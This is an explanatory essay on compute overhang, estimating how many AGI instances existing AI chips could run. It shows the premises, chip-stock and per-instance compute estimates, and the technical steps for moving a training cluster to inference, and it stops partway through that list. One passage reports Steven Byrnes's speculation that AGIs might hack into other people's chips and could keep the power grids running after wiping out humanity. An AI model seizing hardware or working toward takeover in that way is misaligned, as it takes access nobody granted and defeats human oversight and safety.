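# Could AGI run in large numbers on the chips that already exist?

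## The claim, its premises and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual work a skilled human can. Several forecasters expect that many copies could be at work soon after someone builds the first AGI, because the chips to run them would already exist. Their estimates range from millions of copies to tens of billions. "Existing" chips here means the chips in the world when AGI arrives, which could be many more than there are now.

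If existing chips can run AGI, the number of copies can jump within weeks or months. Otherwise, it can grow only as fast as companies make new chips and build data centres for them. A sudden jump would leave governments, companies and workers far less time to adjust. The speed of further AI progress may also depend on whether existing chips can run AGI. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI systems that automate AI research could set off feedback loops strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Such a loop would start with as many AI researchers as the chips available at the time could run.

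### What the chips do

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that do thousands of simple calculations at once. A large language model (LLM), the dominant kind of AI system today, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Running one mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. "Compute" means computing capacity, in either unit.

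Few programs reach a chip's peak arithmetic speed. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can multiply them, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. In much AI work, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time.

In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights using a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model, and an instance is one running copy with its own task.

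A finished model, like any software, can be copied at almost no cost, but each running copy, or instance, needs a steady supply of computation from a chip. One chip, or a small linked set if the model is too big for one chip's memory, can serve a group of instances together, because it can use each weight it fetches for every instance in the group before fetching the next. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, assumes that an H100 chip produces about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second from a model with 70 billion weights. If each instance needs 40 tokens per second, the chip can run 50 instances.

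### The argument in five premises

The case for a sudden, very large AGI population comes down to this:

1. The stock of chips is large.
2. One instance of the AGI needs only a small share of it.
3. The chips can run the AGI algorithm tolerably well.
4. Whoever has the AGI can get the use of the chips.
5. All this is much faster than making new chips.

The first four premises determine how many instances can run, and a short formula holds them together:

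N = (f × S) / (L × r)

S is the combined peak speed of all existing chips, and r is the speed that one instance needs on a chip that suits it perfectly. L is the efficiency loss, the factor by which the algorithm runs below a chip's peak speed because the chip does not suit it. f is the share of the world's chips that the AGI's owner can use. The fifth premise is about dates and does not appear in the formula.

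An error in either of the first two premises changes the estimate proportionally. If the stock of chips is a tenth of what a forecaster assumed, or an instance needs ten times as much compute, then hundreds of millions of instances become tens of millions, which is still an enormous workforce. Only a far larger error would overturn the conclusion. If a single instance of AGI needed a large part of the world's chips, AGI would be rare and expensive, and the number of instances would rise only as more chips were made.

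If existing chips suit the algorithm poorly, N falls in proportion to the lost efficiency, so a tenfold loss makes N ten times smaller. If the loss is so large that the chips aren't worth their electricity, N stays near zero until someone makes a better chip, perhaps a specialised one that gives up flexibility to run one class of algorithm faster or more cheaply. The wait then depends on the lead time from the decision to make a chip until it is in use in a data centre.

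Suppose instead that the chips are suitable but their owners keep them for their current uses. The AGI's developer could then use only its own chips. For a big AI company, that could still mean a great many instances.

The fifth premise can fail in two ways. Moving the chips might be slow because of long contracts or difficult software rewrites, which would spread the jump over years. Or new chips might arrive much faster than they do now, in which case the AGI population would grow rapidly anyway and the existing chips would hardly matter.

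Reassignment means moving existing chips to new work, and it can involve three kinds of change. A company changes the chips' use when it finishes training a model and then runs it on the same cluster. Renting or buying a data centre from another firm changes the chips' user or owner. Replacing LLMs with a new kind of AI on the same chips changes the algorithm, and programmers would then have to write new kernels, which are small programs that carry out a model's basic operations and are each tuned to one type of chip. Some forecasts of a large AGI population need only the change of use. Others need all three changes at once, so they are much more likely to fail.

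### Compute overhang

Hardware that is ready before the software is called compute overhang, or "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang" in older texts. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines it on its reference page *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of that hardware repurpose it, many other powerful AI systems will probably join the first almost at once. If instead the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI will stay rare for a while.

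That page defines an overhang in two slightly different ways. Its opening line describes hardware that people *can* divert to AI as soon as the software exists, whereas the fuller definition requires only that the hardware exist and leaves open whether people could divert it. Dividing the number of chips by the number one instance needs can establish an overhang in the fuller definition's sense, but it doesn't show whether anyone could get the chips in time, which is most of the difficulty.

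The word also has a second meaning, from the debate about pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, explains the worry with a thought experiment in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with much more compute than before, and capabilities jump back to the old trend. Heninger's answer to the title's question is no. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also ties the word to how far leading labs could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, and measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

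In the pause debate, "overhang" means spare compute that could train a better system, whereas the term originally meant spare compute that could run many copies of a finished one. Labs that already train on every chip they can get have no overhang in the pause sense. They may still have a vast one in the original sense, because a cluster big enough to train an AGI may be big enough to run a million copies of it.

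### From idle hardware to busy hardware

The argument took shape in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), in which Shulman and Sandberg responded to reasoning popular with AI optimists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. The optimists held that hardware more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within decades, that human-level software would follow within about twenty years, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), describes the link between hardware and software as weak, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

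The two then asked what follows if the main constraint is hardware, and what follows if it is software. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford. That leaves little computing power for a second copy, and any explosion in machine intelligence can go no faster than hardware growth allows. If it is software, hardware will pass the human level before researchers have the ideas they need. Once they do, there will already be enough computing power to run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that people who think AI is a long way off because software is hard should expect it to arrive abruptly.

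Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave the most compact version in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They supposed that computing power keeps doubling on the schedule of Moore's law while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". Once the software exists, AIs could copy themselves, or people could copy them, across the hardware base, and the AI population might soon exceed the human one. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat all of this hardware as available to any new AI and able to run any software, without discussing who owns the machines or what they are good at.

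Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, added that a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware, according to the notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*. A participant in the group's discussion raised what still looks like the best objection to the early version of the argument. Hardware is useful well before AI reaches human level and can substitute for good software to some extent, so it is unclear why a project close to AGI would have left so much cheap hardware unused. Another participant replied that the right algorithm might not work at all until suddenly it did, but conceded that the sudden jump would then need explaining.

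The objection has held up well as a prediction about idle hardware, since LLM companies bought chips by the tens of thousands without waiting for perfect algorithms. But there is still an overhang, because training a model takes far more compute than running it, and the chips used for training become available when it ends. devrandom starts from the roughly 24,000 GPUs on which Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model. At 50 instances per chip, that cluster could run about 1.2 million instances of the trained model.

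Holden Karnofsky had already built on this gap in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs from comparisons with biology, he assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, the compute used for training would cover 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. The number of copies the training chips could run at once depends on how long training took. If training used the same total compute in three months instead of a year, the cluster must have been four times as fast and could run four times as many copies. Karnofsky went on to suggest that the copies could earn money to rent other people's chips, which might take the population into the billions.

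Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes only the first step of the argument. His definition of "powerful AI", from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, includes the condition that the hardware used for the training run "can be repurposed to run millions of instances" of the finished model, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated it word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), adding that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects the model to be probably similar to today's LLMs, though he allows for a different architecture. His version requires the least of all these, since it involves one company, its own chips and very likely the kind of algorithm they already run. The second premise is its weak point because, as devrandom notes, the first AGI might be a collective of weaker models, which would need more hardware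 per instance and leave room for fewer instances.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how AGI might work, relies on much stronger premises. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that LLMs will never become AGI and that a different, "brain-like" kind of algorithm will. He guesses that over 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superhuman AI. He estimates that an AGI of human level and human speed would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, both to train and to run. He therefore expects the world to have enough chips "lying around" for hundreds of millions of AGIs almost as soon as the first one exists. Some argue that AIs which wiped out humanity would doom themselves, because nobody would be left to run power grids and chip factories, and Byrnes responds that hundreds of millions of AGIs might be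 able to do that work.

Byrnes is the most confident of these writers about the second premise. But Karnofsky and Amodei rely on reusing the training chips to run copies, and a team that trains an AGI on a handful of GPUs has only that handful to reuse. Nearly every further copy has to run on a chip that belongs to someone else and is already in use. Byrnes suggests that the AGIs might hack into other people's chips, or rent them before anyone has bid up the price.

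The third premise is the most uncertain part of his forecast. Existing chips already run LLMs, so anyone can measure how well the chips suit them. But nobody has written the brain-like algorithm, and his figure of one gaming GPU is by his own account a guess, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. If the algorithm were ten times less efficient than he supposes, his estimate would fall from hundreds of millions of AGIs to tens of millions. If it were a thousand times less efficient, the estimate would fall to hundreds of thousands, fewer than devrandom gets from one LLM training cluster.

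## How many instances the existing chips could run

A few hundred thousand AGIs and tens of billions of them can both come out of the same division. Suppose for now that the AGI's owner can use every chip (f = 1) and that the chips suit the algorithm perfectly (L = 1). The formula for the number of instances then shrinks to

N = S / r

or the speed of all the chips together, divided by the speed one instance needs. Analysts know S to within a factor of about two. Nobody knows r to within a factor of a hundred, so most of the disagreement among forecasters is about r.

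### The stock of chips

*AI Chip Sales*, by the research institute Epoch AI, is the best public count of the world's AI chips. It works out the sales of five big chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. It counts chips on delivery, before data centres have installed them, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Including retired chips makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast that most of it was sold in the last two years.

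By the end of 2025 these companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were running by then if a chip takes three months to get from sale to use, or about 12 million if it takes six. The stock had tripled in a year.

Epoch AI finds that the new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Sales came to about 13 million H100e in 2025, so they should reach about 33 million in 2026 if the 2.5-fold growth continues. That would bring the total sold by the end of 2026 to a little over 50 million H100e, with roughly 40 million running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over the latest year, which gives a similar estimate for the number running (16 million × 2.6 ≈ 42 million).

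*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027. Sales so far have been slightly above this forecast.

The H100e is a convenient but crude unit. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on the less precise 8-bit numbers that companies now widely use for inference. The calculations below use 10^15, so they could be too low by a factor of two. The unit also leaves out memory, which has improved faster than arithmetic. Using a newer index that includes memory and the links between chips, Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute grew 2.6-fold.

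### Counting with the brain

The oldest way to estimate r is to ask how much computation the human brain does, since the brain is the only system known to do everything a human can. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. But estimates based on the brain's mechanisms mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and he left a chance of up to 10% that the requirement exceeds 10^21.

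If an instance needs 10^15 FLOP/s, it can run on one H100e. The world's AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported 16 million such instances, and those running at the end of 2026 could support about 40 million. The 2025 figure rises to 1.6 billion if an instance needs 10^13 FLOP/s, and falls to 160,000 at 10^17 and 16 at 10^21.

Byrnes prefers 10^14, which gives 160 million instances for the end of 2025 and 400 million a year later. He defended the number in the comments on Stewart Hunter and Taylor's *Counting AGIs* (2024), a post that estimates the first AGI population in several ways, though he didn't want to publish all of his reasons. Another commenter, who had reached about 10^15 after a few months of research, thought that many people underestimate the complexity of the slow chemistry inside neurons. Byrnes replied that anything looks hopelessly complex to someone who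 doesn't know what it is for. Compiled code from a chess program is baffling to a reader who has never heard of chess, but a programmer who knows the game can write the same thing in a few days. Likewise, a cascade of proteins in a neuron may only add one to a counter. On this view, a programmer has to reproduce what the neuron does and can ignore the chemistry, so the brain's complexity makes AGI hard to invent but doesn't increase the compute needed to run it.

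Existing AI gives the lower figures some support. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that replicating the human visual cortex ought to take millions of times more compute than anyone has ever used, but AI already matches people on a range of perception tests. This is good evidence that software can do some of the brain's jobs with far less compute than the brain uses. It is weaker evidence about r, because an AGI has to do all of the brain's jobs, and the ones no program has yet matched may need the most compute.

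### Counting with tokens

LLMs make it possible to skip the biology. Epoch AI compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's chips could produce in a day, as of about September 2025, with the number needed for one person's daily work. The estimate goes as follows:

1. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, of which about 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users. At the 5–30% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for inference, those chips do about 10^25 operations a day.
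2. GPT-5, then the company's main model, probably used between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight. This allows roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures point the same way: 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from software that calls the model directly, come to 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion.
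3. People think at around 380 words per minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token is worth one human token, 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers.
4. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day therefore costs 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.
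5. Weighing the two conversions together gave a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

GPT-5 could do only some of a worker's tasks, so the 7 million were not equivalent to complete workers. The figure applies to AGI only if running an AGI takes about as much computing power as running GPT-5 did in 2025.

On that assumption, the estimate scales with the number of chips. Seven million worker-equivalents on 480,000 H100e is 14.6 per H100e, so the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could have supplied about 230 million. An instance running around the clock does the work of three eight-hour workers, so that is about 78 million instances. The 40 million H100e of late 2026 could run about 190 million. Scaling the 90% interval the same way gives 4 million to 3.3 billion instances for the end of 2025, and even the upper end is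 well short of tens of billions.

OpenAI's own share had grown to about 1.74 million H100e by December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company split its compute about evenly between inference and research that year. Half of the December total could supply nearly 13 million worker-equivalents at the same rate.

Epoch AI also compared its token estimate of seven million workers with the brain method, but the published comparison is wrong. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by 10^15 operations a second gives about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI describes as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The correct ratio is 70. It falls to 20 after adjusting for working hours, because the 100,000 (more exactly 116,000) are brains running day and night, equal to about 350,000 people working eight-hour days.

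Most of the remaining difference comes from using the chips' speed in practice, whereas the brain method normally uses their peak speed. At peak speed, 480,000 H100e could run 480,000 brain-sized instances, compared with 2.3 million by the token method. The two methods have almost nothing in common, yet their estimates differ by only a factor of five. Some of that agreement may be luck, because both estimates are very uncertain.

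A third estimate, from caseymilkweed's newsletter post *Compute as People*, falls between them. It uses the prices of AI models and the cost of running an H100 to calculate that half an hour on an H100 is equivalent to an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. That is two instances per H100e, compared with nearly five in Epoch AI's estimate.

### Why the same chips can run 14 million agents or 570 million

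The chip capacity an instance needs also depends on how much text it has to keep in context. Instances on the same chip share the model's weights, but each has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for everything the instance has read or written so far. To produce each new token, the chip must read this cache as well as the weights. The cache grows with every token, and no other instance can use it.

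Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the memory and arithmetic limits for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and each instance adds about a quarter of a gigabyte with 8,000 tokens of text in view. Sharing the weights saves so much reading from memory that a rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 instances are using it, when arithmetic becomes the limit. At 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that limit with only 130 instances.

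Epoch AI adjusted the model to match real speed tests, then estimated how many tokens per second all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column divides the output by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed the study allowed for a user.

| Text in view per instance | Output, tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
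|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The two longer settings represent agents, which work through many steps and have to remember them. An AGI doing a person's job would probably belong near the bottom of the table. Thirty-five tokens per second is also fairly low. It equals 126,000 tokens an hour, close to the fewest that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human work in METR's tests.

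A newer estimate, from an October 2026 report by Jason Li listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, covers the AI chips that makers will have shipped through 2027. The chips' memory could hold 33 million to 171 million agents at once if the agents use frontier models (the most capable available), or billions if they use efficient open models. The first AGI will almost by definition be a frontier model, so the lower range looks like the better guide to its first months. The estimate of billions becomes relevant once someone builds a much smaller model with the same ability.

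### What "tens of billions" would require

Running 30 billion instances on 16 million H100e would put nearly 1,900 instances on each chip, each with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is about 1/190 of Byrnes's figure for the brain, 1/1,900 of Carlsmith's, and 1/20 of the bottom of Carlsmith's main range.

An LLM could in principle run on that little computing power. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, it would have roughly 6 × 10^10 operations for each token, enough for a model that uses some 30 billion weights per token. Useful models of that size already exist. But this assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 5–30% of peak, the model could use only about 2 to 10 billion weights per token. It would also have to do a person's work in no more tokens than the person thinks, whereas GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many.

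The other route is to wait for more chips. The stock at the end of 2025 could supply 230 million worker-equivalents, and thirty billion is about 130 times that. If the stock triples every year and each instance keeps needing the same computing power, reaching thirty billion takes about 4.4 years, until the spring of 2030. If efficiency also triples every year, it takes about 2.2 years, until early 2028. Thirty billion full-time instances would need three times as much computing power as thirty billion worker-equivalents, which adds another year in the first case and six months in the second.

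The stock of chips is unlikely to keep tripling every year until 2030. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To keep the stock tripling, annual spending would have to more than double every year, passing $8 trillion in 2029. Spending is unlikely to reach that level unless AI is already speeding up economic growth, in which case the world would have changed a great deal before AGI arrived.

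Combining the two routes is more plausible. The 40 million H100e of late 2026 could supply about 580 million worker-equivalents at the 2025 rate, so a model that needed a fiftieth of GPT-5's compute for the same work would bring the total to about thirty billion. A model with GPT-5's abilities may well become that efficient. But to reach that total with AGI, the AGI would have to be that efficient when it first works, and every AI chip in the world would have to run it.

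### How the published estimates compare

Stewart Hunter and Taylor use the same division, but they count only the computing power the developer used to train the AGI. For an AGI trained in 2030, their brain method gives 22 million instances. Starting from the measured output of H100s, they get 20 million to 225 million, or up to 750 million if future chips make better use of their memory. If the AGI needs as much computing power per token as GPT-4 did, the number is 6 billion. If computing power per token instead rises in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio, the number is between 8,000 and 90,000. They find that last method the least convincing, and they're probably right, since engineers have worked hard to keep the computing power needed per token from rising that way.

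Their post does contain a figure in the tens of billions. The average of all their estimates is 2.8 billion. They then suggest multiplying by three because AIs don't sleep, by four for rival AGI projects, and by two in case training stops and frees its chips, which gives 67 billion. This is weak support for the large claim, because the average covers many years, well into the 2030s, and is dominated by a few huge numbers from the constant-cost method. Without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates, the average drops to 61 million, or 1.5 billion after the same multiplications.

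The largest number in the post is 3 trillion, from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off. The number is this large even though Davidson assumed that each AGI needs 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because he was illustrating a world that performs 10^37 operations a year, about 20 million times what the chips of late 2025 could do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, assuming that frontier models would improve without becoming more expensive to run.

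Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is based on the same requirement as Byrnes's estimate, 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. Running 300 million copies for a year would take about 30 million H100e at peak speed. That was twice the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 but less than the stock a year later, so the world now has as much computing power as Karnofsky in 2022 imagined one developer using.

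Dean's forecast is harder to compare because his AIs think much faster than people. He expects the leading AI company in late 2027 to use 6% of its compute, or roughly a million H100e, to run about a million copies at fifty times human speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million instances at human speed, or fifty per H100e, which is about ten times the rate in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. At Dean's rate, the 100 million H100e he forecasts for that date could run 5 billion human-speed instances, or 15 billion worker-equivalents. He bases his forecast on the assumptions that automated research shrinks the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion within a year, and that the company has its own chips for inference.

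Running each copy faster reduces the total output. On a thousand of the inference chips he imagines, a model with 10 trillion weights could run as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or as 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The fast copies would together produce about a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow ones.

Expressed as human-speed instances per H100e, the estimates look like this:

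| Estimate | Instances per H100e | On 16 million H100e (end of 2025) | On 40 million H100e (end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 16 million | 40 million |
| caseymilkweed | 2 | 32 million | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, tokens | 5 | 78 million | 190 million |
| Byrnes and Karnofsky, 10^14 FLOP/s | 10 | 160 million | 400 million |
| Dean, for late 2027 | 50 | 800 million | 2 billion |

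### If the first AGI is expensive to run

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that the estimates in every row of that table could be too high. Many recent models do better on hard problems by producing a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can multiply the computation per task. If developers reach AGI partly in this way, each instance will need far more computation than today's models do, and the first population could be a hundred times smaller. On the token method, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would then support about 780,000 instances instead of 78 million.

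Developers can make a system more capable with either more training or more computation at run time, so a developer willing to run a very inefficient system can have AGI sooner. Davidson argued similarly in his takeoff report that because so much compute is "lying around", someone will be able to run AGIs while each is still very expensive, and the AGI workforce will at first be smaller than the human one. A large stock of chips therefore reduces its own overhang to some extent, because it brings the first AGI forward to a time when running one is still expensive.

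Stewart Hunter and Taylor allow for the same possibility with a factor for "capabilities per token". If an AI needs a hundred tokens where a person would need one, their population estimates fall a hundredfold, and they consider penalties of up to ten-thousandfold. Their printed formula inverts the factor, so that a worse model would yield more AGIs, but their table applies it correctly. Epoch AI's median already includes some of this penalty, because the METR tests measured how many tokens GPT-5 used rather than how many a person would think. Dividing that median by a hundred is therefore somewhat too large a cut, unless the first AGI uses many more tokens than GPT-5.

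Even the reduced population of several hundred thousand AGIs would greatly expand the AI research workforce, though it would add little to the world's workforce as a whole. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

In response to a related argument of Ord's, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that newer training methods lead to heavier computation at run time, but says that the inference cost of reaching any given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). In a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman used later data and found a steeper fall, with the cost of a given level of performance dropping 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Published rates vary with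 the benchmark, from about threefold a year to a thousandfold.

A hundredfold handicap would disappear in two to three years at Denain's rates, and in a little under two years at 13-fold a year. The wait on existing chips might be longer, because prices also fall when new chips are cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins, and neither lets an old chip run more instances. It might also be shorter, if the first few hundred thousand AGIs work on making themselves more efficient.

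Either way, the reply supports the size of the eventual population much better than it supports the sudden jump. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be nearly seven times larger after the two years it takes running costs to fall a hundredfold. About six-sevenths of the computing power available for AGIs will then come from chips that didn't exist when the first AGI was built.

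## Moving chips from training to running copies

A company that has just trained an AGI on its own cluster can run copies there without anyone's permission. The chips have already been working on the model, and the fast links between them are in place. Amodei's forecast of millions of instances requires only that chips be moved from training to running copies in this way.

### From a training run to a number of copies

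To process one token, a model does about two operations for each weight it uses. Training takes about six, because the program then has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight, which costs roughly four more. If the model uses P weights per token and learns from D tokens, training takes about 6PD operations (engineers usually write 6ND). Running the finished model takes 2P operations per token. A cluster that trained the model in T seconds can therefore produce

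(6PD / T) / 2P = 3D / T tokens per second

provided it runs the model as efficiently as it trained it. The size of the model drops out. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times the cluster to finish on time, and each copy then takes up ten times as much hardware. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* noted that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises D and so the number of copies.

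If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, its cluster processes about 1.9 million tokens per second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same cluster could generate about 5.8 million tokens per second. That is enough for about 700,000 copies running at 8.3 tokens per second, Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. If inference uses the chips only a fifth as efficiently as training did, the cluster could run about 140,000 copies. If the AGI also needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinks, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, those copies would do the work of about 4,000 to 47,000 people working around the clock.

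devrandom's 1.2 million copies look inconsistent with this, since Llama 3 also learned from about 15 trillion tokens and devrandom gave each copy 40 tokens per second instead of 8.3. The explanation is that 24,000 GPUs are far too many for a model with 70 billion weights. At 40% of peak speed they could train it in about eight days, so T is much shorter. A footnote to the post mentions that Meta was still training a 400-billion-weight model, which is a better match for a cluster of that size. If speed falls in proportion to the number of weights, the cluster could run about 210,000 copies of the larger model at 40 tokens per second, or a million at 8.3. An AGI will probably be the largest model its developer can afford to train, so the lower figures are the ones to compare.

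The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough data to check the formula against a real service. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in about 55 days, so 3D/T comes to 9.4 million tokens per second. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours of the company's service in February 2025, when V3 and its sister model R1 generated 168 billion tokens on an average of about 227 machines with eight H800s each. At that rate, the training cluster's 256 machines would generate 2.2 million tokens per second, a little under a quarter of what the formula gives. The service also processed 266 billion tokens of new input in those 24 hours. Including them raises the rate to about 60% of the formula's figure.

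So a fifth seems a reasonable allowance for text written, perhaps slightly low. Dean assumes that inference for customers achieves about 10% of peak speed, against 30–40% for a developer's compute in general. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses 15–35% for ordinary training and 5–20% for training that consists largely of inference.

### Why inference gets less out of the chips

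During training, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens at once. Reading a user's input, called prefill, works the same way and keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. But during writing, called decoding, an instance can't start on its next token until it has finished the last one, so the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every step.

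Running many instances together, or batching, lets them share each read of the weights. On Epoch AI's rack of Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per step. With 100 instances in the batch, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle roughly 95% of the time. A larger batch reduces this idle time, but each extra instance adds its own key-value cache.

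The rack can run out of memory for the cache long before it reaches its arithmetic limit. It has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and the weights take up 0.5. An instance with 8,000 tokens in view needs 0.28 gigabytes of cache, so about 46,000 instances fit. At the 65% of peak arithmetic speed that Epoch AI inferred from real tests, the rack could do the arithmetic for about 157,000 instances writing 8.3 tokens per second each. Memory bandwidth isn't the limit either, since the rack can read its entire memory about 13 times a second even at the 30% of peak bandwidth found in the same tests. With 128,000 tokens in view, each instance needs sixteen times as much cache, and the rack holds about 2,900.

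That example covers instances that mostly write. If each instance had to read 8,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, the chips could do enough arithmetic for only about 52,000 instances, and the two limits would be nearly equal at the shorter length.

A comparison of two Nvidia chips supports the same conclusion. The H20, made for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a machine with eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1 produced 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS's earlier *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 from eight H100s. The H20s produced about a quarter of the output with about a seventh of the arithmetic speed, even though their inputs were twice as long.

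The model in the H100 test has too many weights to fit on a single chip, and the group ran it across 96. It is a "mixture of experts", in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights, so the chips constantly pass tokens to whichever chip holds the right block. This traffic takes time, but a training cluster is well prepared for it because training needs fast links too.

A chip's total output falls steeply when each instance runs faster. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a benchmark by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, measured 74 tokens per second from an H100 when each user had to get 50, enough for about one and a half users per chip. The highest output in any configuration was 1,376 tokens per second.

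Software can recover some of the loss. While some instances generate output, the idle arithmetic circuits can process input for others. A small "draft" model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. According to Epoch AI, this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### The switch itself

Moving a cluster from training to inference takes four steps. The storage speeds published in DeepSeek's *open infra index* show roughly how long the heavy steps take. The times for the other steps are rough estimates.

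1. **Saving the training job.** For a model with a trillion weights, the saved state is about 10–16 terabytes, because it includes running averages that training needs as well as the weights. DeepSeek's storage system can read about 7 terabytes per second. Even if writing were ten times slower, saving would take less than half a minute. Training programs save their state regularly anyway, so a company in a hurry could stop the job and lose only the work since the last save.
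2. **Freeing the machines.** The scheduling software ends the training processes and checks that the chips are healthy. This takes seconds to a few minutes.
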